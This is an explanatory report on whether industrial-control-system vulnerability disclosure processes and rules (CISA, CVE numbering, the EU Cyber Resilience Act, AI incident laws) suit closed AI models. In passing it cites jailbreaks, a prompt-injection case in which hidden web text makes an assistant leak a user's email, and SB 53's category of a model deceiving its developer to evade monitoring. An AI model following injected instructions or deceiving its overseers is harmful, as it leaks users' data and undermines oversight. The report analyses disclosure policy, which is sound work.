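# Can the disclosure system for industrial control system vulnerabilities work for closed AI models?

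## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what a closed AI service is made of

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. Someone who finds one reports it privately to the supplier, the supplier gets time to repair it, and the parties then make it public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), describes the aim as reducing the attacker's advantage while a repair is under way.

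The disclosure process developed around software that customers install on their own machines, and it now also covers the computers that run power grids, waterworks and factories. Companies that sell access to AI models have a related problem, because outsiders find faults in their products and the products contain other firms' software. But many of the leading models are closed, meaning that the developer does not release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and outsiders can only send requests and read the answers. Whether the industrial process can handle faults in such a product depends on which of its steps require access that outsiders lack.

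### The controller and the software inside it

An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. For example, it might open a valve when the level in a tank drops, or trip a breaker when the current rises. Engineers call this class of equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office IT.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the lifetime of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office equipment. A controller often serves one specific process, and the wiring, control program and safety approvals were all done for that unit. Replacing it can mean redoing much of that work, so some controllers run for decades.

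Updating an industrial control system is expensive. Many industrial processes run continuously, so the operator (the organisation that runs the plant) has to schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the operator need to test an update thoroughly first, as NIST points out, and the plant may need revalidation afterwards. Some units are in remote places, and someone has to travel there to install a fix.

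The company that sells an industrial controller seldom wrote all the code in it. Network protocols, the operating system and the engine that executes the plant's control program are specialised products that are expensive to write and to keep compatible with other makers' equipment. Controller makers therefore license them from firms that may sell the same code to their competitors. Buyers can easily miss these embedded components because they deal with one brand and often have no list of what the product contains. Householder and colleagues call the firm that wrote the component the originating vendor, and the makers that build it into their products downstream vendors.

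### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In an invented example, a water company uses a certain controller to run its pumps. A security researcher buys the same model second-hand and discovers that a single overlong message lets anyone on the plant's network replace the control program without a password. She owns the unit, so she can open it, copy its software and crash it as often as she needs.

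She reports the flaw to the controller's maker. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise suppliers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. If the maker does not answer, she can turn to a coordinator, a third party that connects finders with suppliers. CISA fills that role for industrial equipment in the United States, with support from Idaho National Laboratory. Bean (2026), the laboratory's team lead, describes the routine in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*. Analysts check that no earlier case covers the flaw, open a new one, and put the researcher and supplier in touch, preferably through a dedicated online platform.

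Next, the maker's engineers try to reproduce the attack. If they won't cooperate, the laboratory's testing group can try instead. In the invented case, the engineers succeed and trace the fault to a communications library that they license from another firm. They may not have its source code, so the library's author has to join the case. In principle, so does every other manufacturer that bought the library.

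The library's author corrects the code. The controller maker builds the corrected version into an update and tests it, and the researcher tries her attack again on the update. Everyone keeps the flaw secret during this period, called the embargo, and the parties negotiate its length within whatever deadlines apply. Bean describes the laboratory as mediating between the supplier's development cycle and the researcher's disclosure policy, with an allowance for rollout time. CISA warns that a longer embargo is not necessarily safer, because attackers may find the flaw independently and each additional participant makes a leak more likely. A flaw in an embedded component increases the risk of a leak because many makers need to know about it. Where nobody can produce a fix, the parties agree on mitigations instead, such as blocking the vulnerable port at the firewall.

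At some point the flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a standard public number that lets the researcher, the maker and the water company's scanning software refer to the same flaw. CVE numbering authorities assign these numbers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 such authorities across 42 countries in May 2026, most of them software suppliers. A supplier normally has the first right to number flaws in its own products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find flaws in other firms' software, keeps that priority. The AI company may not assign a number if the supplier is a numbering authority. If the supplier is not one, the AI company can publish a record after 72 hours, provided no other authority has done so.

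The CVE record usually carries a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is calculated from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account. NIST used to add its own score to every record in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST stopped routinely rescoring flaws that a numbering authority had already scored (NIST, 2026). A supplier that assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws may therefore be the only party that scores them.

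On the agreed day the maker publishes an advisory, and the researcher and CISA typically publish too. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the severity, the fix, and what to do in the meantime. CISA wants suppliers to issue it in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format that a plant's software can match against its inventory, but few suppliers do. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined the nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Only 12.4% had advisories in CSAF, while 73.9% had advisories on ordinary web pages. Just 13.4% of the vulnerabilities came with a specific, usable alternative to patching. Only two entries were for industrial control software itself, though Huff and colleagues estimate that about 65% could plausibly be found in a plant, for instance on an engineer's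 workstation.

The water company carries out the last step. Its engineers have to work out which of their pumps use the affected controller, test the update, and wait for the next planned stoppage to install it. Until then, their plant has a publicly known flaw, which is why the missing workarounds matter so much.

### Why the parties coordinate

Householder and colleagues place disclosure between two extremes, telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone, and cite earlier research that found neither socially optimal. If the researcher had published on the first day, attackers would have learned how to exploit the flaw before the water company had a fix to install. If she had kept silent, the maker would have had no reason to repair the flaw, and someone else could have found and used it.

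A third, less obvious option is the silent fix, in which the maker repairs the flaw but does not mention it in the release notes. A water company is unlikely to stop its pumps to install an update described only as "improved stability". CISA advises against silent fixes and repeats CERT/CC's observation that customers are far less likely to install them.

Much of the argument for publishing vulnerabilities is that someone other than the supplier has to act on them. A hosted service runs only on the supplier's machines, so nobody else has to act to repair it. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the supplier of a cloud service can repair it in place, and that public disclosure of such flaws is less common. There are still other reasons to publish, since customers may want to know whether the flaw exposed their data, and other suppliers may have the same problem. These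 reasons are weaker because the supplier can repair its service without customers or other suppliers doing anything.

### The layers of a closed AI service

A closed AI service is a hosted service built around a model. Users can reach the same model by several routes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface, and other firms' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that a useful report names the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

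Around the model sit layers with different owners. The table gives the usual arrangement, though companies differ and one firm may own several layers.

| Layer | Who owns it | Who can examine it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers learned in training | The model developer | The developer; outsiders see only answers | The developer, mainly by further training |
| System instructions, standing text that the model reads before a user's request | The developer, or a customer building a product on the model | Their author; some developers publish theirs | Their author, without retraining |
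| Safety filters, programs that screen requests and answers | Usually the developer, sometimes the host or a customer | The owner; outsiders see only what gets through | The owner |
| Serving software, which queues requests and runs the model | The developer or the cloud host | The owner, unless the code is open | The owner |
| Open-source libraries | Volunteers, foundations or companies | Anyone can read the code; only the firm running it knows which version is in use | The maintainers write the fix; the firm running the library installs it |
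| Cloud machines, storage and networks | A cloud company, or the developer itself | The host; the developer sees its own part | The host, apart from settings that the developer controls |
| Training data | Data suppliers, publishers and the developer | The supplier and the developer; anyone, where the data is public | Either can correct the data, but the model changes only with more training |
| Connected tools, such as search or email | Often other companies | The tool's owner; users can test it | The tool's owner; the developer or customer can disconnect it |

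The open-source row is closest to the controller case. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that numerical libraries such as NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch already have CVE records. An outsider can read the code and report a bug to the maintainers, who publish a fix. The AI developer is then in the same position as the controller maker, because its product contains another firm's faulty component, and as the water company, because it has to install the update itself.

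When a company builds a product on a closed model, the model is the embedded component. The company can rewrite its own system instructions, but it can't inspect or repair the model's weights, and it can't always tell when they have changed. Cattell and colleagues observe that end users of most commercial models can't readily tell which version they are using, and that after a repair nobody outside the provider can reproduce the original problem. By contrast, the researcher with the second-hand controller could keep the old unit and demonstrate the flaw years later.

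### What the word "flaw" covers

People who report AI problems use "flaw" more broadly than security engineers use "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without an attacker. Cattell and colleagues had earlier proposed a narrower definition, unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so whether something counts as a flaw depends on what the developer wrote down beforehand. Under either definition, flaw reports include different kinds of problems that need different handling.

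Some flaws in a closed AI service are ordinary software bugs. For example, a fault in the serving software might show one customer another customer's conversation. An engineer can find the faulty code, correct it and test the correction, as with any website.

Other weaknesses concern what the model has learned. A certain phrasing may get it to give instructions it normally refuses to give (a jailbreak), or hidden text on a web page may get it to forward a user's email. No single line of code is at fault. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy may be retraining, a changed design or a narrower purpose. A developer can also add a filter in front of the model. Reports are also harder to validate, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. One junk message that gets past a spam filter gives the filter's supplier very little information, but a repeatable way of getting past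 it is worth reporting. For many such weaknesses, whoever checks the report therefore needs a success rate rather than a single demonstration, although some failures are unacceptable even once.

An incident is an event that has already done harm or broken a policy, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. The cause might be a bug, a learned weakness, or a customer who gave the agent too much access. Householder and colleagues also distinguish incidents from vulnerabilities in conventional software, where an incident may or may not involve a vulnerability.

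OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products. It generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to problems on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy does not cover jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and the company directs those reports to separate channels.

Which steps of the water company's case still work depends on the kind of problem. A bug in the service can be reported and repaired in much the same way, with no installation step, but it is unclear who outside the AI company would ever learn of it. A learned weakness raises questions much earlier, at validation, when someone has to decide how often an attack must succeed, what would count as a repair, and which version a public record should name. It may also be a transferable flaw, one that works against other developers' models, which raises the question of who warns those developers.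 In an incident, the order reverses because the harm comes first. The people affected need to hear of it before anyone has a fix, and the cause may turn out to be in any row of the table.

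## The written rules for controller vendors, and how far they reach hosted AI

Everyone cooperated in the water company's case, but CISA has no general power to make a controller maker answer a researcher or repair a flaw. If the maker stalls, CISA can publish the flaw itself. Since September 2026, the European Union has legally required makers to report some flaws and fined those that don't, but the duty begins only once attackers are using the flaw. Both systems cover some online services, and they partly cover closed AI services.

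### CISA's five steps and the 45-day limit

CISA's program covers services as well as products, according to AFCEA, a US association for defence and security technology, and includes industrial control systems, medical devices and ordinary IT. CISA divides a case into collection, analysis, mitigation coordination, application of mitigation, and disclosure. Bean notes that in addition to receiving reports, analysts search open sources and use CISA's own vulnerability analysis. CISA and the supplier then assess the flaw and its risk, and work on a patch or workaround.

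The fourth step, application of mitigation, matters most for industrial equipment. Where possible, CISA works with the supplier to give operators enough time to obtain, test and apply the fix before the flaw becomes public. The case ends with a public advisory, and CISA coordinates its timing with the supplier and the person who reported the flaw.

Under CISA's policy, if a supplier doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timeframe for a fix, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, whether or not a patch exists. Because the count starts with that attempt, a supplier can't delay the date by ignoring CISA's email. A supplier with a credible schedule can take longer than 45 days. CISA also adjusts the timing for active attacks, risks to public safety, and how hard the fix is to build.

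CERT/CC uses the same 45-day default for every case it accepts. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it plans for publication 45 days after the first attempted contact, unless it agrees on another date with the reporter. In its disclosure policy, CERT/CC concedes that this is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and argues that a shorter deadline wouldn't help.

This threat of publication would mostly affect an AI company's reputation, although publication could also help customers who can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a tool. CERT/CC accepts that cloud problems can go through coordinated disclosure, although people often report them directly to whoever runs the service. But a hosted service has no operators who need advance warning, and by day 45 the supplier may have changed the service, so a coordinator could no longer demonstrate the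 flaw.

### What the July 2026 guide asks of suppliers

In July 2026, CISA published a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide is advisory and carries no penalties. Its intended readers are software manufacturers and online service providers, both of which it calls "suppliers", so they include companies that sell access to closed models.

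The agencies want each supplier to publish a disclosure policy and to keep vulnerability reports out of its ordinary customer support queue, where staff might overlook or leak them. They give two to three business days for acknowledging a report only as an example, and they don't set a number of days for the repair. Each supplier should state its own repair timeframe, fixed or negotiable, and release a fix within it even if that means departing from the normal product schedule.

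The advice on secrecy is firmer. Suppliers should avoid blanket restrictions on disclosure, including non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. A supplier that hires an outside firm to run its bug bounty (payments for reporting flaws) should check that the firm doesn't impose such an agreement. Under this advice, an AI company could still ask a researcher to wait while it repairs a flaw, but it shouldn't require permanent silence from everyone who reports one.

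CISA and its partners also recommend that suppliers assign CVE identifiers to flaws their own staff find. They argue that the records alert other firms in the supply chain, and that US government agencies rely on them to decide what to fix. When a flaw belongs to a well-known class of mistakes, developers should look for others of the same kind and assign identifiers to those too. Recording internally found flaws may matter more for closed AI than for controllers, because most of what anyone learns about a closed model's weights and serving code will come from inside the company.

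Other parts of the guide fit AI less well. Under the guide, suppliers should limit researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm that a flaw exists, and they may prohibit repeatedly accessing the system. These limits make sense for a broken login page, where one successful entry proves the flaw, but a report of a learned weakness needs a success rate, which takes repeated attempts. An AI company that copied the guide's list of prohibited activities word for word could stop researchers from collecting evidence that its own engineers need.

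Customers can put some pressure on suppliers to follow the guide. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, a notice from the US water sector's security information centre, suggests that utilities check a vendor's disclosure policy, CVE records and advisories before buying. A company choosing between closed models could ask for the same things.

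### Who decides what gets a CVE number

The current numbering rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional concerns of computer security. They also give a broader definition, which is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues' definition of an AI flaw is close to the broader one but also covers safety policies and other undesirable effects. Much of the difficulty in applying the rules to AI comes from that difference.

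Most of the rules on how a numbering authority recognises a vulnerability are recommendations rather than requirements. An authority should assign a number to a vulnerability within its scope if it has reasonable evidence and someone has made the vulnerability public or is expected to. If a supplier says its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should accept that.

The right of first refusal works differently before and after publication. Once a flaw is public, the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation such as CISA that oversees a group of numbering authorities. If the Root finds that a vulnerability exists, it must direct another authority to number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

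Before publication, the supplier has more control. If it accepts that a vulnerability exists but doesn't want to assign it a number, the requester can go to an authority of last resort, or assign the number directly if the requester is an authority with suitable scope. If the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists, the requester's only option is a formal dispute.

A dispute normally goes first to the numbering authority, which is often the supplier whose decision is being disputed. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gave the authority three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five to decide it. A second version has applied since July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. The earlier version suggested issue trackers, the product's security policy and engineering findings as evidence. A controller's owner can produce her own engineering findings,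 but in a dispute over a closed model, the company holds nearly all of this material and the outsider has a set of saved conversations.

The August revision gave outsiders one useful protection. A numbering authority must offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict its assignment or publication. An authority that fails to do this effectively gives up its right of first refusal. An AI company that is a numbering authority would therefore risk losing control over the numbering of its own flaws if it accepted requests only from people who sign a secrecy agreement.

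Vulnerabilities in hosted services are eligible for CVE records. The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities from deciding eligibility solely on the type of technology, and names cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. If every affected product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The record can identify the product by name, version and dates, so a record about a hosted model could state when users were exposed, even if the company never gave the faulty version a public number.

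But an eligible vulnerability doesn't always get a record. An authority must not assign a number to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to publish, unless someone else has published it or is expected to. A company can therefore avoid creating a CVE record by fixing its service quietly. The rules recommend publishing and numbering a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. OpenAI's practice of generally not numbering server-side problems can be consistent with this if customers had nothing to do or assess. The practice is harder to defend when a flaw may have exposed customers' conversations, though even then OpenAI would be departing from a recommendation, not breaking a requirement.

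Authorities also shouldn't assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes any model that a developer uses only internally.

### Three AI flaws under the CVE rules

Suppose an open-source serving library mixes up two requests, and one customer sees part of another's answer. This is an ordinary vulnerability. If the AI developer finds it and is a numbering authority, it must notify the library's maintainers and give them the first chance to assign a CVE number if they are also an authority. All products that contain the faulty code share one number, as they would if the code were in controllers from a dozen makers.

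The developer then installs the corrected library. Under the rules, updating a component doesn't create a new vulnerability in the product that uses it, and any advisory for the product should cite the library's number. But no rule requires the developer to issue one. Without one, outsiders would learn that the library had a flaw, but not which AI services had been running it or for how long. A controller's owner faces a similar problem when the maker says nothing.

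In the second case, an assistant with access to a user's email reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends some of the user's messages to a stranger. The user has lost confidential data because an attacker exploited a weakness, so the case meets the definition, and an authority can't dismiss it just because a language model was involved.

Ownership is less clear. The model's developer may argue that the email tool gave the assistant too much access, and the tool's owner may answer that the model shouldn't have followed instructions on a web page. The rules recommend separate numbers for weaknesses that can be fixed independently, and a single number when an authority can't tell whether they can be. If two authorities can't agree on which of them should assign a number, the lowest-ranking body that oversees both decides. This procedure was made for disputes between software suppliers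 but could work here too. The leak would still get a number only if the developer, the tool's owner or the person who found it made it public.

Assigning a CVE number is much harder in the third case, where someone can talk a model out of its safety rules. If a user persuades a model to explain how to make a poison, nobody has entered the developer's network or read another customer's data. The CVE Program recommends against assigning numbers to behaviour that has no security impact. Its examples of security impact include greater access for an attacker, reduced availability and other breaches of security policy. A developer could treat its safety rules as a security policy and assign a number, or it could say that they concern content and refuse.

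A second obstacle is that, under the rules, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability. The Program clarified this provision in August 2026. The provision doesn't mention safety filters or refusal training, but both fit the description fairly well because developers expect them to fail sometimes.

The provision allows exceptions where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. If a filter skips any text in a particular character encoding, an engineer can find and correct the mistake, and the flaw could reasonably get a number. A researcher with one phrasing that defeats a model's refusals on almost every subject might argue that the protection is fundamentally ineffective. Few developers would accept that description of their own product, and under the dispute process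 the researcher would usually have to argue the point with them first.

Flaws that transfer between AI models may also be numbered differently from flaws that controllers share. A faulty library gets a single number that covers every product containing it. When products don't share vulnerable code, or an authority isn't sure whether they do, the rules recommend a different number for each. A jailbreak that worked against five developers' models could receive five numbers, assuming all five companies accepted it as a vulnerability. The models might share training data that explains the common weakness, but nobody outside the companies could establish that from the models' answers alone. Outsiders would most need a shared number in this case, but they wouldn't have the one that helps people trace an embedded component across brands.

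This could change if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue, because the Program must then consider revising its rules. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should also lean towards assigning a number. For now, the rules leave room for a developer to create CVE records for jailbreaks, but an outsider can't easily force an unwilling developer to do so.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act makes suppliers report

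The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns part of this voluntary practice into law. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, lists programmable logic controllers, the standard industrial controllers, among the products covered. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most other requirements, including those on secure design and vulnerability handling, apply from 11 December 2027.

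The reporting duties also apply to products sold before these dates. They continue after the maker has stopped supporting a product, so they cover controllers that have been running for decades. Makers don't have to search their old products for attacks, or report attacks they knew about before September 2026.

Two kinds of event trigger a report: actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. For the first, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it puts, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

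In the water company's case, the researcher's report would trigger neither duty. The maker could know of a serious flaw for months without having to tell any authority, as long as it had no reliable evidence of an attack. The Act allows anyone to report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national response team or to ENISA, but as of October 2026, ENISA had left voluntary reports for a later phase of its reporting platform.

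A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable event. The warning need include little more than the fact that the event has happened and where in the EU the product is sold. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the maker must send a fuller notification describing the product, the problem, and what the maker and its users can do. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the repair may take.

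The date of awareness can be disputed. In guidance from July 2026, the European Commission treats a maker as aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt that assessment, Addleshaw Goddard warns. The reporting platform doesn't record when the maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to an independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The maker has to prove the date from its own records. Failing to meet the reporting duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

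Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team hold back a report when sharing it would be riskier than waiting and handling restrictions wouldn't be enough. For example, the maker may expect to have a fix within 72 hours, or the report may contain enough information for an unskilled attacker to build an exploit. If the team is already acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, it may also wait until the delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties have agreed to disclosure.

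An embargo can therefore continue after a mandatory report, but the maker must still file the report. If reports about AI models ever enter this system, the exception for easily copied exploits could apply often, because a full description of a jailbreak usually includes the words that make it work.

The maker must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the problem and any steps they can take. Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a risk-based notice, with no general requirement to publish. If the maker is slow, the national team may tell users itself. For a severe incident, the team may inform the public, or order the maker to do so, when that is in the public interest. Once a fix is available, ENISA adds publicly known vulnerabilities from these reports to a European database, with the maker's agreement.

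### Components from other firms, and services on someone else's computers

The maker of the finished product is responsible for reporting vulnerabilities in its embedded components, even if another company wrote the faulty code. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the maker doesn't have to report if attackers can't reach the code in its product, or haven't exploited it there. That judgement has to be quick, so the law firm advises makers to use their supply contracts to require early notice of vulnerabilities.

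From December 2027, a maker that identifies a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, whether or not attackers have exploited the vulnerability. If the maker has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. The CVE rules already require something close to this of supplier authorities, but without legal force. Other makers that use the same component still depend on the component's author to warn them.

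Whether these rules cover a closed AI model depends on how people access it. The European Union counts remote processing as part of a product if the product's maker developed the software, or had it developed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. Cloud services that someone else designed, outside the maker's responsibility, don't count. According to Addleshaw Goddard, software that runs remotely and that users merely access is out of scope unless it supports a product's functionality.

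A closed model that people use only through a website or a programming interface is therefore likely to fall outside the Act. But if a controller maker trained its own model to detect faults and ran it on its own servers as a function of the controller, the Act would cover the model. The AI companies' own apps are harder to classify. In an example from the Act's introductory text, a mobile app needs an interface or database provided through a service that the app's maker developed, and that service is in scope. A chatbot app from the model's developer seems to fit this example. On that reading, the Act would cover the model when a customer used it through the app but not through the website.

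When a company builds its product on another firm's model, the model is probably an external dependency. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the consultancy Thomas Murray, notes that the Commission's guidance separates a maker's own remote processing from external dependencies and third-party components, for which the maker owes due diligence. The company can then have reporting duties that the model's developer doesn't, while the developer holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. The EU's network security rules, NIS2, apply directly to larger cloud providers, but they concern significant incidents at the provider and have different reporting thresholds and recipients.

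Even a developer covered by the Act may not have to report every jailbreak, though attackers use them all the time. A person who persuades a model to break its rules is often using an ordinary account, with the owner's permission to send requests, so it is debatable whether getting the forbidden answer counts as exploitation "without permission of the system owner". Theft of a user's email through a connected tool would be a much clearer case of such exploitation.

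### Laws on AI incidents

Legislators have written separate reporting duties for AI developers, most of which apply only to serious harm. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

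The law lists four such incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model each count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closest to an ordinary flaw report because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

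Under this law, a developer wouldn't have to report the serving-library bug or the email leak, and would have to report a jailbreak only if catastrophic harm followed. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services without going through the company. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

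New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

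The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones, which the law describes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

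A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". An initial report is due within two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. Developers update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Theft of the weights is reportable under the code even if no one is injured, unlike in California.

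None of these AI laws requires a developer to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and none creates a public identifier that customers could look up. A developer can meet every deadline in them without telling the companies that build on its model about a weakness. The voluntary system for controllers starts much earlier, when somebody finds a weakness, and normally ends in a public notice.

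| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the report | Deadline | Is the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA coordination (voluntary) | Someone reports or CISA finds a vulnerability | The supplier, with CISA as coordinator | Negotiated; CISA may publish from day 45 if the supplier is unresponsive or sets no reasonable timeframe | Yes, normally through an advisory |
| July 2026 joint guide (advice) | A supplier receives a report or finds a flaw itself | The supplier | Acknowledge within a stated time, such as two to three business days; the supplier sets the time for repair | Yes, with a CVE record and an advisory |
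| CVE rules (binding on numbering authorities) | A vulnerability that is public or soon will be | The authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier | 72 hours to respond once the flaw is public | Yes, but no record if nobody discloses the flaw |
| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerabilities | Reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a product | A national CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Affected users, and all users where appropriate; later a public database entry if the maker agrees |
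| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | A severe incident affecting a product's security | A national CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | Affected users; the public if the national team decides so |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
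| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | No notice of each incident; the office issues annual reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty to publish |

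## What the advisory records show about industrial disclosure in practice

The US government has published advisories on industrial equipment since 2010, so there is a long record for judging the disclosure process. Vendors fix most of the flaws that researchers report to them, but a case typically takes three months or more, and the advisories often omit information that operators need. Outsiders usually can't tell how quickly a vendor responded, because hardly anyone publishes the dates. Few of these problems depend on whether anyone can inspect the product, so a disclosure system for closed AI models could have many of the same problems.

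### How long a case takes

ICS-CERT, a team in the Department of Homeland Security, coordinated industrial cases before CISA took them over. It published figures for 2015 and 2016 on how quickly it handled them. The team opened a ticket for each report and closed it once the vendor's customers had had time to install the fix, or once it was clear that the vendor wouldn't provide one. The figures therefore cover more than the time a vendor needed to write a patch.

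Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a blog on industrial security, used the first report to point out that ICS-CERT resolved only 27% of the 2015 tickets within 50 days and that 29% were still open at day 200. Both numbers match the chart in ICS-CERT's report. The blog compared them with the 45-day disclosure policy and concluded that the team had a very generous idea of a reasonable timeframe. This is a little harsh, since the policy allows more time to vendors with a credible schedule and the tickets include the time customers take to install fixes.

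In its annual review for the same year, ICS-CERT gave a much better figure. It said that the average time to close a ticket had fallen from 108 days in 2014 to 55 days in 2015. That average can't describe the tickets in the chart. If 29% of tickets took more than 200 days, they alone add at least 58 days to the average (0.29 × 200), even if the team closed every other ticket on the day it arrived. Using the lowest value in each of the chart's ranges gives a minimum average of 94 days:

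(0.27 × 0) + (0.23 × 50) + (0.14 × 100) + (0.07 × 150) + (0.29 × 200) = 94

The 55 days can't be the chart's median either. Half the tickets took up to 100 days and half took longer, so the median was about 100.

ICS-CERT didn't explain how it calculated the 55 days. It most likely left out old tickets, for example by averaging only those it both opened and closed that year. In 2015 the team made a point of clearing its oldest cases, and closed 35 tickets that had been open for more than a year. It also received 189 new ones. If it closed about 190 tickets, those 35 alone would have put the average above 60 days. The chart is better evidence than the 55-day figure because it at least shows how the times were spread.

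The team closed 76% of the tickets that were more than a year old by raising them with the vendors' senior management. This suggests that a coordinator can speed up a stalled case without legal power over the vendor.

For fiscal year 2016, ICS-CERT changed its method to count only tickets it closed that year, and it warned readers to be careful when comparing the results with earlier years. It closed 143 tickets, which took 128 days on average, with a median of 94 days and a range of 2 to 680 days. It opened 186 tickets that year, so its backlog was growing, and these figures may leave out some of the slowest cases.

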